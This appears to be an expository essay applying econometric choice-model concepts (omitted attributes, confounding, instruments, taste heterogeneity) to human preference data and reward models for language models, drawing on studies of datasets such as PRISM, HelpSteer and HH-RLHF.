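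Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a model could in principle learn the right answer from any of the training sets. With unlimited data, it could separate the two properties at any correlation below 1. An economist who had the two scores could probably have separated them with 15,000 comparisons, because even at a correlation of 0.9, truthfulness and instruction-following favor different responses in roughly 2,000 pairs. The reward model first had to find both properties in the text, and when they usually rise together, a single feature for general quality predicts preferences almost as well as two separate ones. Correlation that would only make an economist's estimates less precise may therefore do more harm when the features are unknown.

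### Naming features after the fact

A developer can also learn the features first and name them later. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the embeddings of two responses. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few active features, on average four out of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the feature's values. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature relates to a response being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

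Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. That is a large share for so few features, but about a third of the improvement remains unexplained. On Arena, the strongest preference was against refusals. Refusing lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful.

The method also shows which features vary between the two responses, and so what a dataset can measure. In a choice experiment, the researcher knows this from the design. In PRISM, which samples responses from 21 models, the responses differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Another dataset, Community Alignment, asks a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in topic and content. A developer can check which features vary before paying for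 any judgments.

Movva and colleagues estimate which features divide people. They gave each annotator in Community Alignment a separate coefficient for each feature and measured how much the coefficients varied across annotators. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most annotators disliked the paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

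This doesn't contradict the rotation result, because that result doesn't assume sparsity. If two responses usually differ in caution or in length but seldom in both, separate features for caution and length give a sparser description than their sums and differences. But if the longer response is usually also the more cautious one, a single combined feature is sparser than two separate ones. The language model might name that feature "thorough", and the name can hide the poor overlap, meaning that few pairs vary caution and length separately.

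Even a well-named feature may not have a meaningful coefficient. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these data could learn to penalise it even when a user has asked about it. The researchers say they can't be sure their features cause the choices.

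*SparseRM* (2025) also produces named features. It builds a reward model on sparse features from inside the language model Gemma 2. The features that best separated truthful from untruthful answers included ones labelled "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead prompts a language model to infer written principles from the preference judgments. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, the autoencoder found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this method did.

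Features may change from one training run to the next. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder that functions well may still learn features that aren't reproducible. *Aligned Training* (2026) offers a way to make them more stable. Until that works reliably, a developer who reports what annotators disagree about should check that the same feature appears in a second run.

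### Randomised texts and edited pairs

Developers can randomise which responses an annotator sees, but this randomises whole texts, which isn't enough to isolate the effect of one feature. Fong and Grimmer show why with an invented example about campaign advertisements. Negativity lowers turnout from 50% to 39% when an advertisement discusses policy and from 40% to 35% when it doesn't. Half of all advertisements discuss policy, so negativity lowers turnout by 8 points on average. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Average turnout is therefore 10.7 points lower among people who saw a negative advertisement than among those who saw another kind, even though chance decided who saw which. The extra 2.7 points arise because the negative advertisements discuss policy less often.

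To avoid this bias, the other properties of the texts must either be independent of the one under study or have no effect on the response. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) sets out a similar condition for features that researchers discover in the texts. Fong and Grimmer emphasise that text has an advantage over most observational data, because every property that could bias the result is in the text, and a researcher who thinks of one can measure it and adjust for it. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) generate the texts with a language model and use its internal representation of them for the adjustment. The researcher then doesn't have to think of every property, but the representation must still contain the ones that matter.

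A more direct approach is to edit a response so that only one feature changes, and ask people to compare the two versions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such pairs, which would bring annotation closer to a choice experiment. But it is hard to change only one feature. Removing the kidney warning from the ibuprofen answer, for example, also makes the answer shorter. To keep the length the same, the editor has to add something else, which may also affect annotators' choices. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, automate the editing by turning individual autoencoder features up or down as a language model writes. They too warn that producing and checking controlled variation takes more care than it usually gets.

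A single edited pair also shows the effect of an edit in only one setting. A warning that helps in an answer about ibuprofen may be tiresome in one about vitamin C. Fong and Grimmer therefore recommend writing many versions of each text, so that accidental differences vary and researchers can adjust for them. They tested this approach with texts about protesters in Hong Kong. Information about earlier American legal commitments substantially raised support for the protesters in both the original experiment and a repeat. For a developer who wants to know how much users value a warning, using many edited pairs across many prompts is probably the nearest equivalent to varying the fare in a choice experiment.

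### Predicting book choices from reviews

Economists now use learned features in choice models. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, showed 9,265 people ten books and asked which one they would buy, then removed the chosen book and asked again. The researchers fitted several models to the first choices and used them to predict the second. In the best model, a pre-trained network turned customer reviews into embeddings, and principal component analysis reduced these to a few main dimensions. Two of those dimensions replaced named attributes in a mixed logit.

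The model with reviews cut the error in predicted second choices by 23% compared with a plain logit. The best model with named attributes, a mixed logit that used the number of pages and the year of publication, cut it by 11.7%. Of the people who first chose the self-help book *Dopamine Detox*, 35% switched to *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, another self-help book. The plain logit predicted 14%, the model with named attributes 22% and the model with reviews 27%.

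So learned features can beat named ones at prediction, but the experiment has a lot of structure that preference annotation usually lacks:

- The same ten books appear in every first choice, and each has its own constant in the utility function. The constants absorb whatever makes a book popular on average, so the learned features only have to explain which books appeal to the same people. In annotation, most responses appear too rarely to have a constant of their own.
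- The researchers drew each book's price and position at random, which gave them two known attributes that varied independently of the text.
- They assumed that tastes for the different dimensions are uncorrelated. That is the kind of assumption that selects one set of axes, and here it serves prediction, with no claim that readers think along those axes.

Even so, learned features only approximate what readers care about. Christensen and Compiani show that this biases predictions about substitution, and that when the approximation is poor, the model behaves more like a plain logit. They derive a correction from the pattern of the model's misfit. On the book data, it raised the share of books whose closest substitute the model identified correctly from 40% to 70%. The correction works for questions in which the books themselves stay the same, such as what people buy when a book becomes unavailable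 or its price rises.

Compiani and colleagues likewise treat the link between embeddings and choices as a correlation, and recommend the method only for predictions in which the embeddings stay fixed, such as the effects of a merger or a new price. A publisher who wanted to rewrite a book so that more people would buy it would need to know the causal effect of its features. A developer who trains a language model on a learned reward is in the same position, because the training changes the texts.

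## Differences in taste and attributes the model leaves out

Learned features only approximate what people care about, so some of it is usually missing from the model. As a result, people with identical tastes can appear to disagree. Write person $n$'s utility from option $j$ as

$$U_{nj} = \beta_n^{\top}x_j + \gamma_n^{\top}w_j + \varepsilon_{nj},$$

where the model includes $x_j$ but leaves out $w_j$. Taste heterogeneity is lasting variation between people in the weights $\beta_n$ and $\gamma_n$. The unobserved attributes are $w_j$, properties of the option that affect choices but don't appear in the model. Weights belong to the person and attributes to the option, so two people who look at the same option face the same $w_j$.

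An unobserved attribute is one the researcher doesn't observe, though the person choosing may see it. In preference annotation, an attribute is unobserved if the network's learned features don't capture it. A network can easily extract a text's length, but accuracy is harder because the network would have to distinguish true claims from false ones.

### One taste that looks like two

Suppose every annotator gives length a weight of 0.2 and accuracy a weight of 1, and the reward model has a feature for length but none for accuracy. If two responses differ by $\ell$ in length and $a$ in accuracy, the utility gap between them is $0.2\ell + a$ for every annotator.

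On technical prompts, longer responses tend to be more accurate, with $a = 0.6\ell + u$. In casual chat they tend to ramble and get more wrong, with $a = -0.4\ell + u$. Here $u$ is the leftover variation in accuracy, which averages zero and has nothing to do with length. Substituting for $a$ gives

$$\text{technical: } 0.2\ell + 0.6\ell + u = 0.8\ell + u, \qquad \text{chat: } 0.2\ell - 0.4\ell + u = -0.2\ell + u .$$

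The apparent weight on length is therefore 0.8 on technical prompts and −0.2 in chat. In general, if the unobserved attribute rises by $\delta_k$ per unit of the observed one on topic $k$, the apparent weight is $\beta + \gamma\delta_k$. Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias.

Now suppose everyone has the same taste, but programmers judge all the technical prompts and other annotators judge all the chat. A latent class model that uses only length will still divide them into two types, one that likes long responses and one that mildly dislikes them. A developer who relied on this result might give the second group shorter answers to everything, including their technical questions, where shorter answers are less accurate.

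Omitted attributes can also hide real differences in taste. If programmers weighted length at −0.4 and the others at 0.6, both groups would appear to weight it at 0.2.

The figures of 0.8 and −0.2 don't account for the leftover variation $u$. Averaging a logit over $u$ gives approximately another logit with smaller coefficients. If $u$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the coefficients shrink by about a sixth, to roughly 0.67 and −0.17, so their signs still differ. But if accuracy varies more on one topic than on the other, the coefficients for that topic shrink more, and its annotators will also seem to have a lower scale.

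A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it could learn to reward length on technical prompts and penalise it in chat without distinguishing between types of people. That model would fit these data exactly as well as the one with two types. No programmer judges chat, so the data lack overlap between topics and types of people, and collecting more judgements in the same way won't help.

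Chintagunta, Dubé and Goh (2005) studied this problem in households' recorded supermarket purchases. Their paper, *Beyond the Endogeneity Bias*, allowed for brand characteristics that changed from week to week and that the researcher couldn't measure. Ignoring these characteristics could inflate the estimated differences between households in their preferences and sensitivity to price. A firm could then overestimate the benefit of marketing aimed at individual households, much as a developer could overestimate the benefit of personalised answers.

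### Specialist annotators

Data companies assign annotators by topic. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the prompt's language if it wasn't English. The instructions also differed by topic. For example, annotators judging code had to consider whether it contained enough comments.

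The judgments also differ between parts of the dataset. Annotators mostly said that one response was clearly better on general, science and coding prompts, but more often said that the two were close on multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the multilingual annotators came from a different company, and the company that supplied the others may have trained them to give stronger judgments. The second is that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. They suggest that these prompts were easier because of the collection they came from, but the coding prompts came from the same collection and don't show the same pattern. This favours the first explanation, although coding questions may be harder.

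Some methods look for types of people without knowing who made each judgment. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, model the probability of a click as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_0)\big),$$

and call the components $k$ subpopulations. The weight of each component depends on the prompt $x$, so a component can just as well represent a topic. It can also represent a criterion. To build some of their training data, Shen and colleagues took responses that people had rated on several criteria, derived a separate set of preferences from each criterion and mixed them together. A mixture fitted to such data may predict choices well, but its components need not be groups of people.

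Shen and colleagues also prove that a single reward function cannot perfectly fit a population made up of different groups. The proof assumes that every group contributes at least some minimum share of the judgments on every prompt. If annotators specialise completely, that minimum is zero and the proof no longer guarantees any extra error.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a reward model for personalisation with several "experts", parts of the network that specialise in different inputs. One expert's description covers requests for help with cooking or home repairs, and another's covers legal advice. These are kinds of question, and one person may ask both.

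### What choice data can rule out

In *Discrete Choice Models with Multiple Unobserved Choice Characteristics*, Athey and Imbens (2007) asked which patterns of choice would prove that a model has left something out. They assumed unlimited data on how often people with given recorded characteristics, such as age, choose each option. With one market and a few distinct options, even these data can prove almost nothing. The plain logit fits any set of market shares if the researcher can set each option's utility freely, so the data can't reject independence of irrelevant alternatives.

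Researchers can test more explanations when some options have the same recorded attributes. Suppose two bus routes take equally long and cost the same, but most students choose route A. Different tastes for time and money can't explain this, so route A must have some unrecorded advantage. If most pensioners choose route B, then no single unrecorded attribute that everyone likes can explain both groups' choices. Students and pensioners might weigh two such attributes differently, perhaps frequency and free seats.

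Athey and Imbens proved that two such attributes are always enough, however many options there are and however the shares vary between groups. One is enough if some people may like having more of it and others less. The number of hidden attributes in a model that fits well therefore depends on the assumed form of utility, and the same may be true of the number of hidden dimensions a developer finds in annotators' judgments. Reordering the options in the proof gives a different utility function that fits equally well, so even a perfect fit doesn't identify what the hidden attributes are.

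Athey and Imbens detect differences in taste by comparing markets. Suppose two cities have the same buses and cars, but trains cost more in one of them. If people with the same recorded characteristics had the same tastes, a logit model would imply the same ratio of bus riders to drivers in both cities. If the ratio differs, either tastes vary or an unrecorded attribute of the buses or cars differs between the cities. Athey and Imbens rule out a difference in unrecorded attributes by assuming that these are the same in every market. Technical prompts and casual chat can't be treated as two such markets, because their texts differ.

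The condition does hold when the same responses appear in several comparisons. If everyone has the same tastes and a logit model is correct, the odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. In the earlier example of three descriptions of Paris, 70% of annotators preferred romance to art and 90% preferred art to food. The odds are 7 to 3 and 9 to 1, which multiply to 21 to 1, so about 95% should have preferred romance to food, but only 60% did.

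Unmeasured accuracy can't explain this gap if everyone values accuracy equally, because each description is equally accurate in every comparison. A developer can therefore use the gap to detect disagreement without knowing who made which judgment. The check works only if the logit model is correct and similar annotators judge all three pairs.

### What a short scenario leaves unsaid

Designed experiments arguably have the same problem. Manski (1999), in *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios*, pointed out that respondents have less information than they would in a real choice, so their answers mix preferences with expectations about what the researcher left out. As *Statistical Analysis of Choice Experiments and Surveys* (2005) notes, the design of the question can't control how respondents fill those gaps.

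The algebra is the same as for length and accuracy. Suppose two commuters have identical tastes, with a weight of −0.1 on a minute and −0.5 on a euro. One of them assumes that a higher fare signals a more reliable trip, and values that reliability at 0.2 per euro. This commuter's apparent weight on a euro is −0.3, so they seem to value a minute at 33 cents, while the other, who doesn't make that assumption, values it at 20 cents.

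One remedy is to ask people for the probability that they would choose each option. Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024), in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, asked 202 Australians this about pairs of cars described by eight attributes, including price, fuel type and driving range. About 80% of the answers were strictly between 0 and 100%, so most respondents weren't certain what they would do. Some of this uncertainty may be indecision rather than missing information. Pedersen, Mørkbak and Scarpa, in *Handling resolvable uncertainty from incomplete scenarios in future doctors' job choice*, distinguish between uncertainty that people expect to resolve by finding out more before a real choice and uncertainty that would remain.

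People may also differ in how incomplete they find the same scenario. Kettlewell and colleagues note that this would appear in the model as a difference in scale. When they added one parameter to let scale vary between people, the fit improved greatly, and the log-likelihood rose from 653 to 763. This is consistent with their account, but differences in how carefully people answer could produce the same result.

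A choice experiment can mistake respondents' assumptions for their tastes. Annotation can too, so the difference is partly one of degree. A researcher worried about reliability can add it to the form or tell respondents to assume that both trips are equally reliable. But a developer can't tell annotators to assume that two responses are equally accurate when they can see that one is wrong.

In a choice experiment, everyone gets tasks from the same design, so if two large groups have clearly different weights, the people in them differ in their tastes or assumptions. In preference annotation, groups with the same tastes and assumptions can still have different estimated weights because they read different texts. Users who choose their own topics can produce the same pattern as specialist annotators.

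### Disagreement about the same two responses

Annotation has incomplete scenarios too, because the annotator often has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. In one example from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server's virtues, and the other imitates its command line and waits for input. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

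Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of such disagreements in two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read a sample of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

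| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

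A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Underspecified requests and response style account for most of the labels. Errors appear in only 14% and 24% of the pairs in the two datasets, which counts against the common assumption that disagreement is mostly noise. But the labels involve judgment, and three of the researchers agreed moderately when they labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

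Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections". Everyone judged the same two texts, so the disagreements must come from the annotators' tastes, assumptions or mistakes. The paper's categories of disagreement don't separate these three, because they mainly describe how the responses differ. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who picks the short one may like brevity in general, or may think that this user wanted a quick answer. Only the first is taste heterogeneity, which should also appear in the same person's judgments of other prompts.

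### The same annotators on other topics, and the same pairs for everyone

The simplest test is to give programmers some casual chat to judge. In the example, leaving aside the leftover variation, the two explanations predict the following for a pair in which one response is longer by one unit:

| Explanation | Programmers who pick the longer response in chat | Programmers and others on the same technical pair |
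|---|---|---|
| Two tastes for length | 69% | 69% and 45% |
| One taste, with accuracy left out | 45% | 69% and 69% |

About a hundred independent judgments would be enough to distinguish 69% from 45%. Giving technical prompts to the other annotators is a weaker test, because they may not be able to tell which code is correct. If they noticed only the length, 55% would pick the longer response, a result that fits neither explanation.

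This test requires data that link each judgment to an annotator. *MixDPO* (2026) compares several datasets in this respect. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators and Community Alignment has 3,196, and both include prompts that encourage disagreement about values. The dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants comes from about 115 annotators, but it doesn't identify who made each judgment, so no one outside the company can track an annotator's judgments across topics.

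The last column of the table requires common items, which are pairs that annotators from different groups all judge. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five judgments for each pair, but they come from the pool that handles the pair's subject. Sending a few hundred pairs to two pools would show whether the pools differ. The developer would also have to keep the disagreements. For each pair, Wang and colleagues keep only the three judgments that agree most, and they drop the pair if even those are far apart. This may give cleaner training data, but it removes much of the evidence about differences in taste.

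With enough judgments of each common pair $j$, the developer can give the pair its own constant $\alpha_j$:

$$\Delta V_{nj} = \alpha_j + (\beta_n - \bar\beta)\,\ell_j ,$$

where $\Delta V_{nj}$ is the utility gap for person $n$, $\ell_j$ the difference in length and $\bar\beta$ the average weight on length. The constant absorbs everything about the pair that all annotators value equally, including accuracy. Chintagunta and colleagues handled their supermarket data in much the same way, with a constant for each brand in each week.

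The constant can't account for differences in how much annotators value accuracy. Where longer responses are also more accurate, annotators who value accuracy will still appear in the model to value length. Some of the common pairs should therefore differ in length but not in accuracy, which the developer can arrange by editing the responses. To check whether disagreement comes from different assumptions about the user, the developer can add a sentence to the prompt that says what the user wants and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

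## Assigned choice sets and prompts written by users

In a choice experiment, the researcher decides which choice set each person sees. A developer who gives programmers some casual chat to judge does the same. When the researcher assigns choice sets at random, the set a person gets is unrelated to their tastes.

Suppose a random half of the commuters see a bus fare of €1 and the rest see €3, with everything else the same. 60% of the first group choose the bus, compared with 45% of the second. Because the groups were assigned at random, they contain the same mix of hurried and thrifty people, apart from sampling error, so the 15-point difference is the effect of the fare. On real buses, the €3 route might serve a richer district, and the difference would then combine the effects of fare and income.

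*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) explains what researchers can conclude from random assignment. In one experiment, respondents saw pairs of imaginary immigrants and chose which one to admit. Software randomly assigned each immigrant's education, profession, country of origin and other attributes. The difference between how often respondents chose profiles with and without a college degree estimates the degree's average effect. This estimate is valid whether respondents maximise utility or follow a rule of thumb, so it doesn't depend on the logit model.

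In preference annotation, the person judging the responses often wrote the prompt, as in ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons. Developers usually draw both responses independently from the same model, as Cai and Li (2025) note in *Users as Annotators*.

After a user sends a prompt, the system still picks the two responses at random, in the simplest case without regard to who the user is. The clicks on a given prompt therefore show how the responses affect the choices of people who write that prompt, but not what anyone else would choose.

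In longer conversations, the options can also depend on the person. In the PRISM dataset, first-turn responses come from 21 models, but later responses come only from the model the user preferred in the first turn. If some users prefer a chatty model at the start, they will supply most of the later comparisons between chatty responses.

### The medical expert's question

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this problem with potential outcomes, a standard tool of causal inference. Let $L(x;y,y')$ be 1 if a person would choose response $y$ over $y'$ on seeing prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. Each person has a potential outcome for every prompt and every pair of responses, but the data record only the few that the person actually saw. To estimate the average potential outcome from those few, one normally assumes that there is no unobserved confounding:

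$$L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \quad \text{for all } x, y, y'.$$

In words, the condition is that what people would choose is independent of which prompt $X$ and responses $Y$ and $Y'$ they got. Random assignment guarantees this, but the condition can easily fail when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts. They ask more specialised questions, which lead to answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do.

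Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are medical experts. Asked about a drug interaction, 80% of the experts and 30% of the others would prefer the technical answer. If the developer put the question to everyone, 35% would choose the technical answer. But suppose only 90 experts and 45 others ask such a question, and those 45 have the same tastes as other laypeople. The technical answer then wins 63% of the recorded comparisons.

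63% is the right figure for a developer who only wants to satisfy the people who ask about drug interactions. It becomes misleading when the developer applies it to other people or questions. For example, a reward model trained on these clicks might favor jargon in general, including in answers about colds, which mostly laypeople ask about.

If the developer knows who the experts are, it can solve the problem by estimating the two groups' preferences separately. This requires overlap, meaning that some laypeople ask technical questions and some experts ask simple ones.

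### Judging helpfulness and harmlessness

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much confounding harms a reward model, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless assistants. In one part, annotators asked for help and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and judged which response was less harmful. The two parts have very different prompts, so the original data contain little evidence of which response someone focused on harmlessness would choose for an ordinary request for help.

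Other researchers had filled this gap with synthetic judgments, so every pair had a judgment on both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this augmented version to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective. The sets differed in $\rho$, the probability that the type of prompt matches the annotator's objective. The two are unrelated at $\rho = 0.5$, as they would be if prompts were assigned at random, and always match at $\rho = 1$, as in the original data.

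All the reward models received the annotator's objective and a numerical summary of the text from Llama 3, but not the type of prompt. The researchers compared three architectures:

- The base model feeds the summary and the objective into a single network, which outputs the reward.
- The multihead model first turns the text into 512 learned features without using the objective. Two separate final parts, or heads, then compute the reward for helpfulness and for harmlessness.
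- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the annotator's objective from the 512 features. Training rewards features that make this guess fail. The aim is to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping whatever affects the reward.

The researchers then tested the models on new pairs. In the table, "mismatched" means that the annotator judges prompts of the type that belongs to the other objective. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

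| $\rho$ in training | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
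| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When prompts and objectives always match in training, every model scores below 55% on mismatched cases. A developer who tested only on matched cases would pick the adversarial model, which does best on those but worst on mismatched cases.

Adversarial training helps most when the confounding is strong but incomplete. Compared with the multihead model, it adds 2.7 points on mismatched cases at $\rho = 0.8$ and 2.6 at 0.9, but less than one point at 0.5. At $\rho = 1$ it adds nothing, because prompt type and objective are then the same variable, and no architecture can separate their effects using such data.

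Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.9 makes only about 3,000 of the 30,000 comparisons mismatched, but it raises the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases by 5.4 points, more than half of the total gain from full randomisation. The base model gains just one point from the same change, so the better architecture and the better data work best together.

The main limitation is that the models were given each annotator's objective, which real users don't declare. The multihead model needs the objective to choose a head, and the adversarial model also needs it to train the guessing network. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographic data and earlier conversations. It isn't known how well the models would work with such guesses. The synthetic judgments may also differ from the choices people would have made.

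### Traces of the user in real data

There is some evidence that reward models pick up facts about users from ordinary annotation data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 small reward models on different subsets of the users in PRISM, and did the same for the Community Alignment dataset. They compared how well the models predicted each judgment with and without that judgment in the training data.

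In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen judgments by people with at most a secondary education. These people's English and topics resembled those of the others, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Although the models never received anyone's education level, Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. The evidence is indirect, because a group with unusual tastes would also be harder to predict.

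Self-written prompts also make it hard to tell careful users from careless ones. Cai and Li propose showing each user responses from two different models, A and B, where A is better on average. They assume that user $j$ picks model A's response with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu_j - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $\eta_j$ runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention, and $\mu_j$ is the probability that an attentive user would pick A on that user's prompts. If user $j$ picks A 60% of the time, they could be fully attentive, with prompts on which A is only slightly better ($\eta_j = 1$, $\mu_j = 0.6$). They could also be mostly inattentive, with prompts on which A always wins ($\eta_j = 0.2$, $\mu_j = 1$).

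Cai and Li mostly assume that $\mu_j$ is the same for all users, which is plausible if they ask similar questions. If their questions differ, the method could discard the judgments of careful users whose questions are easy enough for both models. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

Assigning the prompts would avoid these problems, but people might be given prompts whose answers they can't judge. Any commuter in the survey can say whether they would pay €3 for a faster bus, but a layperson may be unable to judge two answers to a cardiologist's question. Users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions, as Cai and Li point out. A reasonable compromise is to let people write most of their prompts and assign the rest at random from a common pool, leaving out prompts that need expertise the person lacks.

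### The price of cable television

Preference annotations for prompts that users write themselves resemble market data more than data from a choice experiment. In a market, shoppers decide where to shop and sellers decide what to charge, and both know things that the economist doesn't. Similarly, users choose prompts that suit their needs, and the model adapts its responses to those prompts.

Economists call a variable endogenous if it is correlated with $\varepsilon$, the part of utility that the researcher doesn't observe. Price is the usual example, because better products tend to cost more and the researcher can't measure everything that makes them better. In *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, Petrin and Train (2009) illustrate this with data on 11,810 American households in 172 local markets. Each household chose among an antenna, basic cable, premium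 cable and a satellite dish. The price of basic cable ranged from $16 to $45 a month.

An ordinary model of these choices gave a price coefficient of −0.02 for households with the lowest incomes. The coefficient was positive for three of the five income groups, which would mean that people want cable more when it costs more. It is more likely that cable companies charge more where the programs are better.

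The standard remedy needs an instrument, a variable that shifts the price but is unrelated to the unobserved quality and affects choices only through the price. Petrin and Train used the average price that the same cable company charged in other markets. A company's costs affect its prices everywhere, but high prices in Texas shouldn't make the programs in Ohio any better. The control function method then takes two steps:

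1. Predict the price $p$ from the instruments and the observed attributes, together written $z$, and keep the part that the prediction misses, $e = p - a^{\top}z$.
2. Estimate the choice model with $\lambda e$ added to the utility of cable.

If cable costs more in a town than $z$ can explain, $e$ is positive, and the programs there are probably better than the recorded attributes suggest. Including $e$ controls for that unrecorded quality, so the model estimates the effect of price from the remaining variation. With this correction, the price coefficient for the lowest income group was −0.10, five times as large as without it, and the coefficients for all five groups were negative. A different method, which gives each product in each market its own constant, produced −0.09.

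The correction depends on a valid instrument. If a company advertises nationally, its prices in other markets may reflect demand shared with the market being studied, as well as its costs. Petrin and Train, who use such prices as their instrument, call this type "widely used but controversial". When they replaced it with the average demographics of each market, the estimated effect of price became stronger, as one would expect if the original instrument had partly reflected demand.

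### What could serve as an instrument for text

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends instrumental variables for reward models that have learned to favor length, bullet points or a confident tone. Instruments are hard to find because a variable that shifts the length of a response must not also change its accuracy, tone or anything else people care about.

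The identity of the model that wrote a response fails this test. The models that respond in the first turn of PRISM are chosen at random, and some write longer responses than others, but they also differ in accuracy and style. Verhoeven and colleagues found that model identity was the strongest determinant of how their reward models performed in PRISM, so it affects far more than length.

A better candidate is a hidden instruction, such as "answer in more detail", that the developer's software adds for a random half of the responses. On the technical prompts described earlier, each extra unit of length came with 0.6 units of accuracy, so a reward model that left out accuracy gave length a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2. If the instruction adds one unit of length and doesn't change accuracy, comparing responses with and without it gives the correct 0.2. If the longer response also has room for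 another correct fact, worth 0.1, the comparison gives 0.3. This is much closer than 0.8 to the value of length alone, and it is the number a developer needs when deciding whether to give the model that instruction.

The instrument for the prompts could be a suggested question that the software shows to randomly chosen users. Some laypeople would then ask technical questions they would not have thought of on their own. The results would apply only to people who take up such suggestions.

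Both ideas work for a few named properties at a time. Separating the effects of several endogenous variables requires at least as many instruments as variables, and a reward model has far too many learned features for that. But a developer can assign prompts and control how the model writes its responses, whereas an economist studying cable television can't set the prices. Annotation resembles market data largely because of how developers choose to collect it.

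### When the responses hardly differ

Random assignment can't reveal a preference if the options never differ in the relevant way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model nearly always gives secular advice, no number of comparisons will show which users prefer which kind of response.

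Zhang and colleagues ran a survey to find out how common this is, and its design comes close to a choice experiment with texts. The 15,000 participants, from five countries, each saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. Each prompt came with an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 and three responses that the researchers had selected. On most prompts, two of the selected responses expressed opposite values and the third was balanced.

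The analysis used two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from "survival", which stresses economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country differed widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The responses matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

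This figure probably understates how well the models do, because it leaves out every choice in which a participant picked the ordinary Llama response, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. With those choices included, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned away from it.

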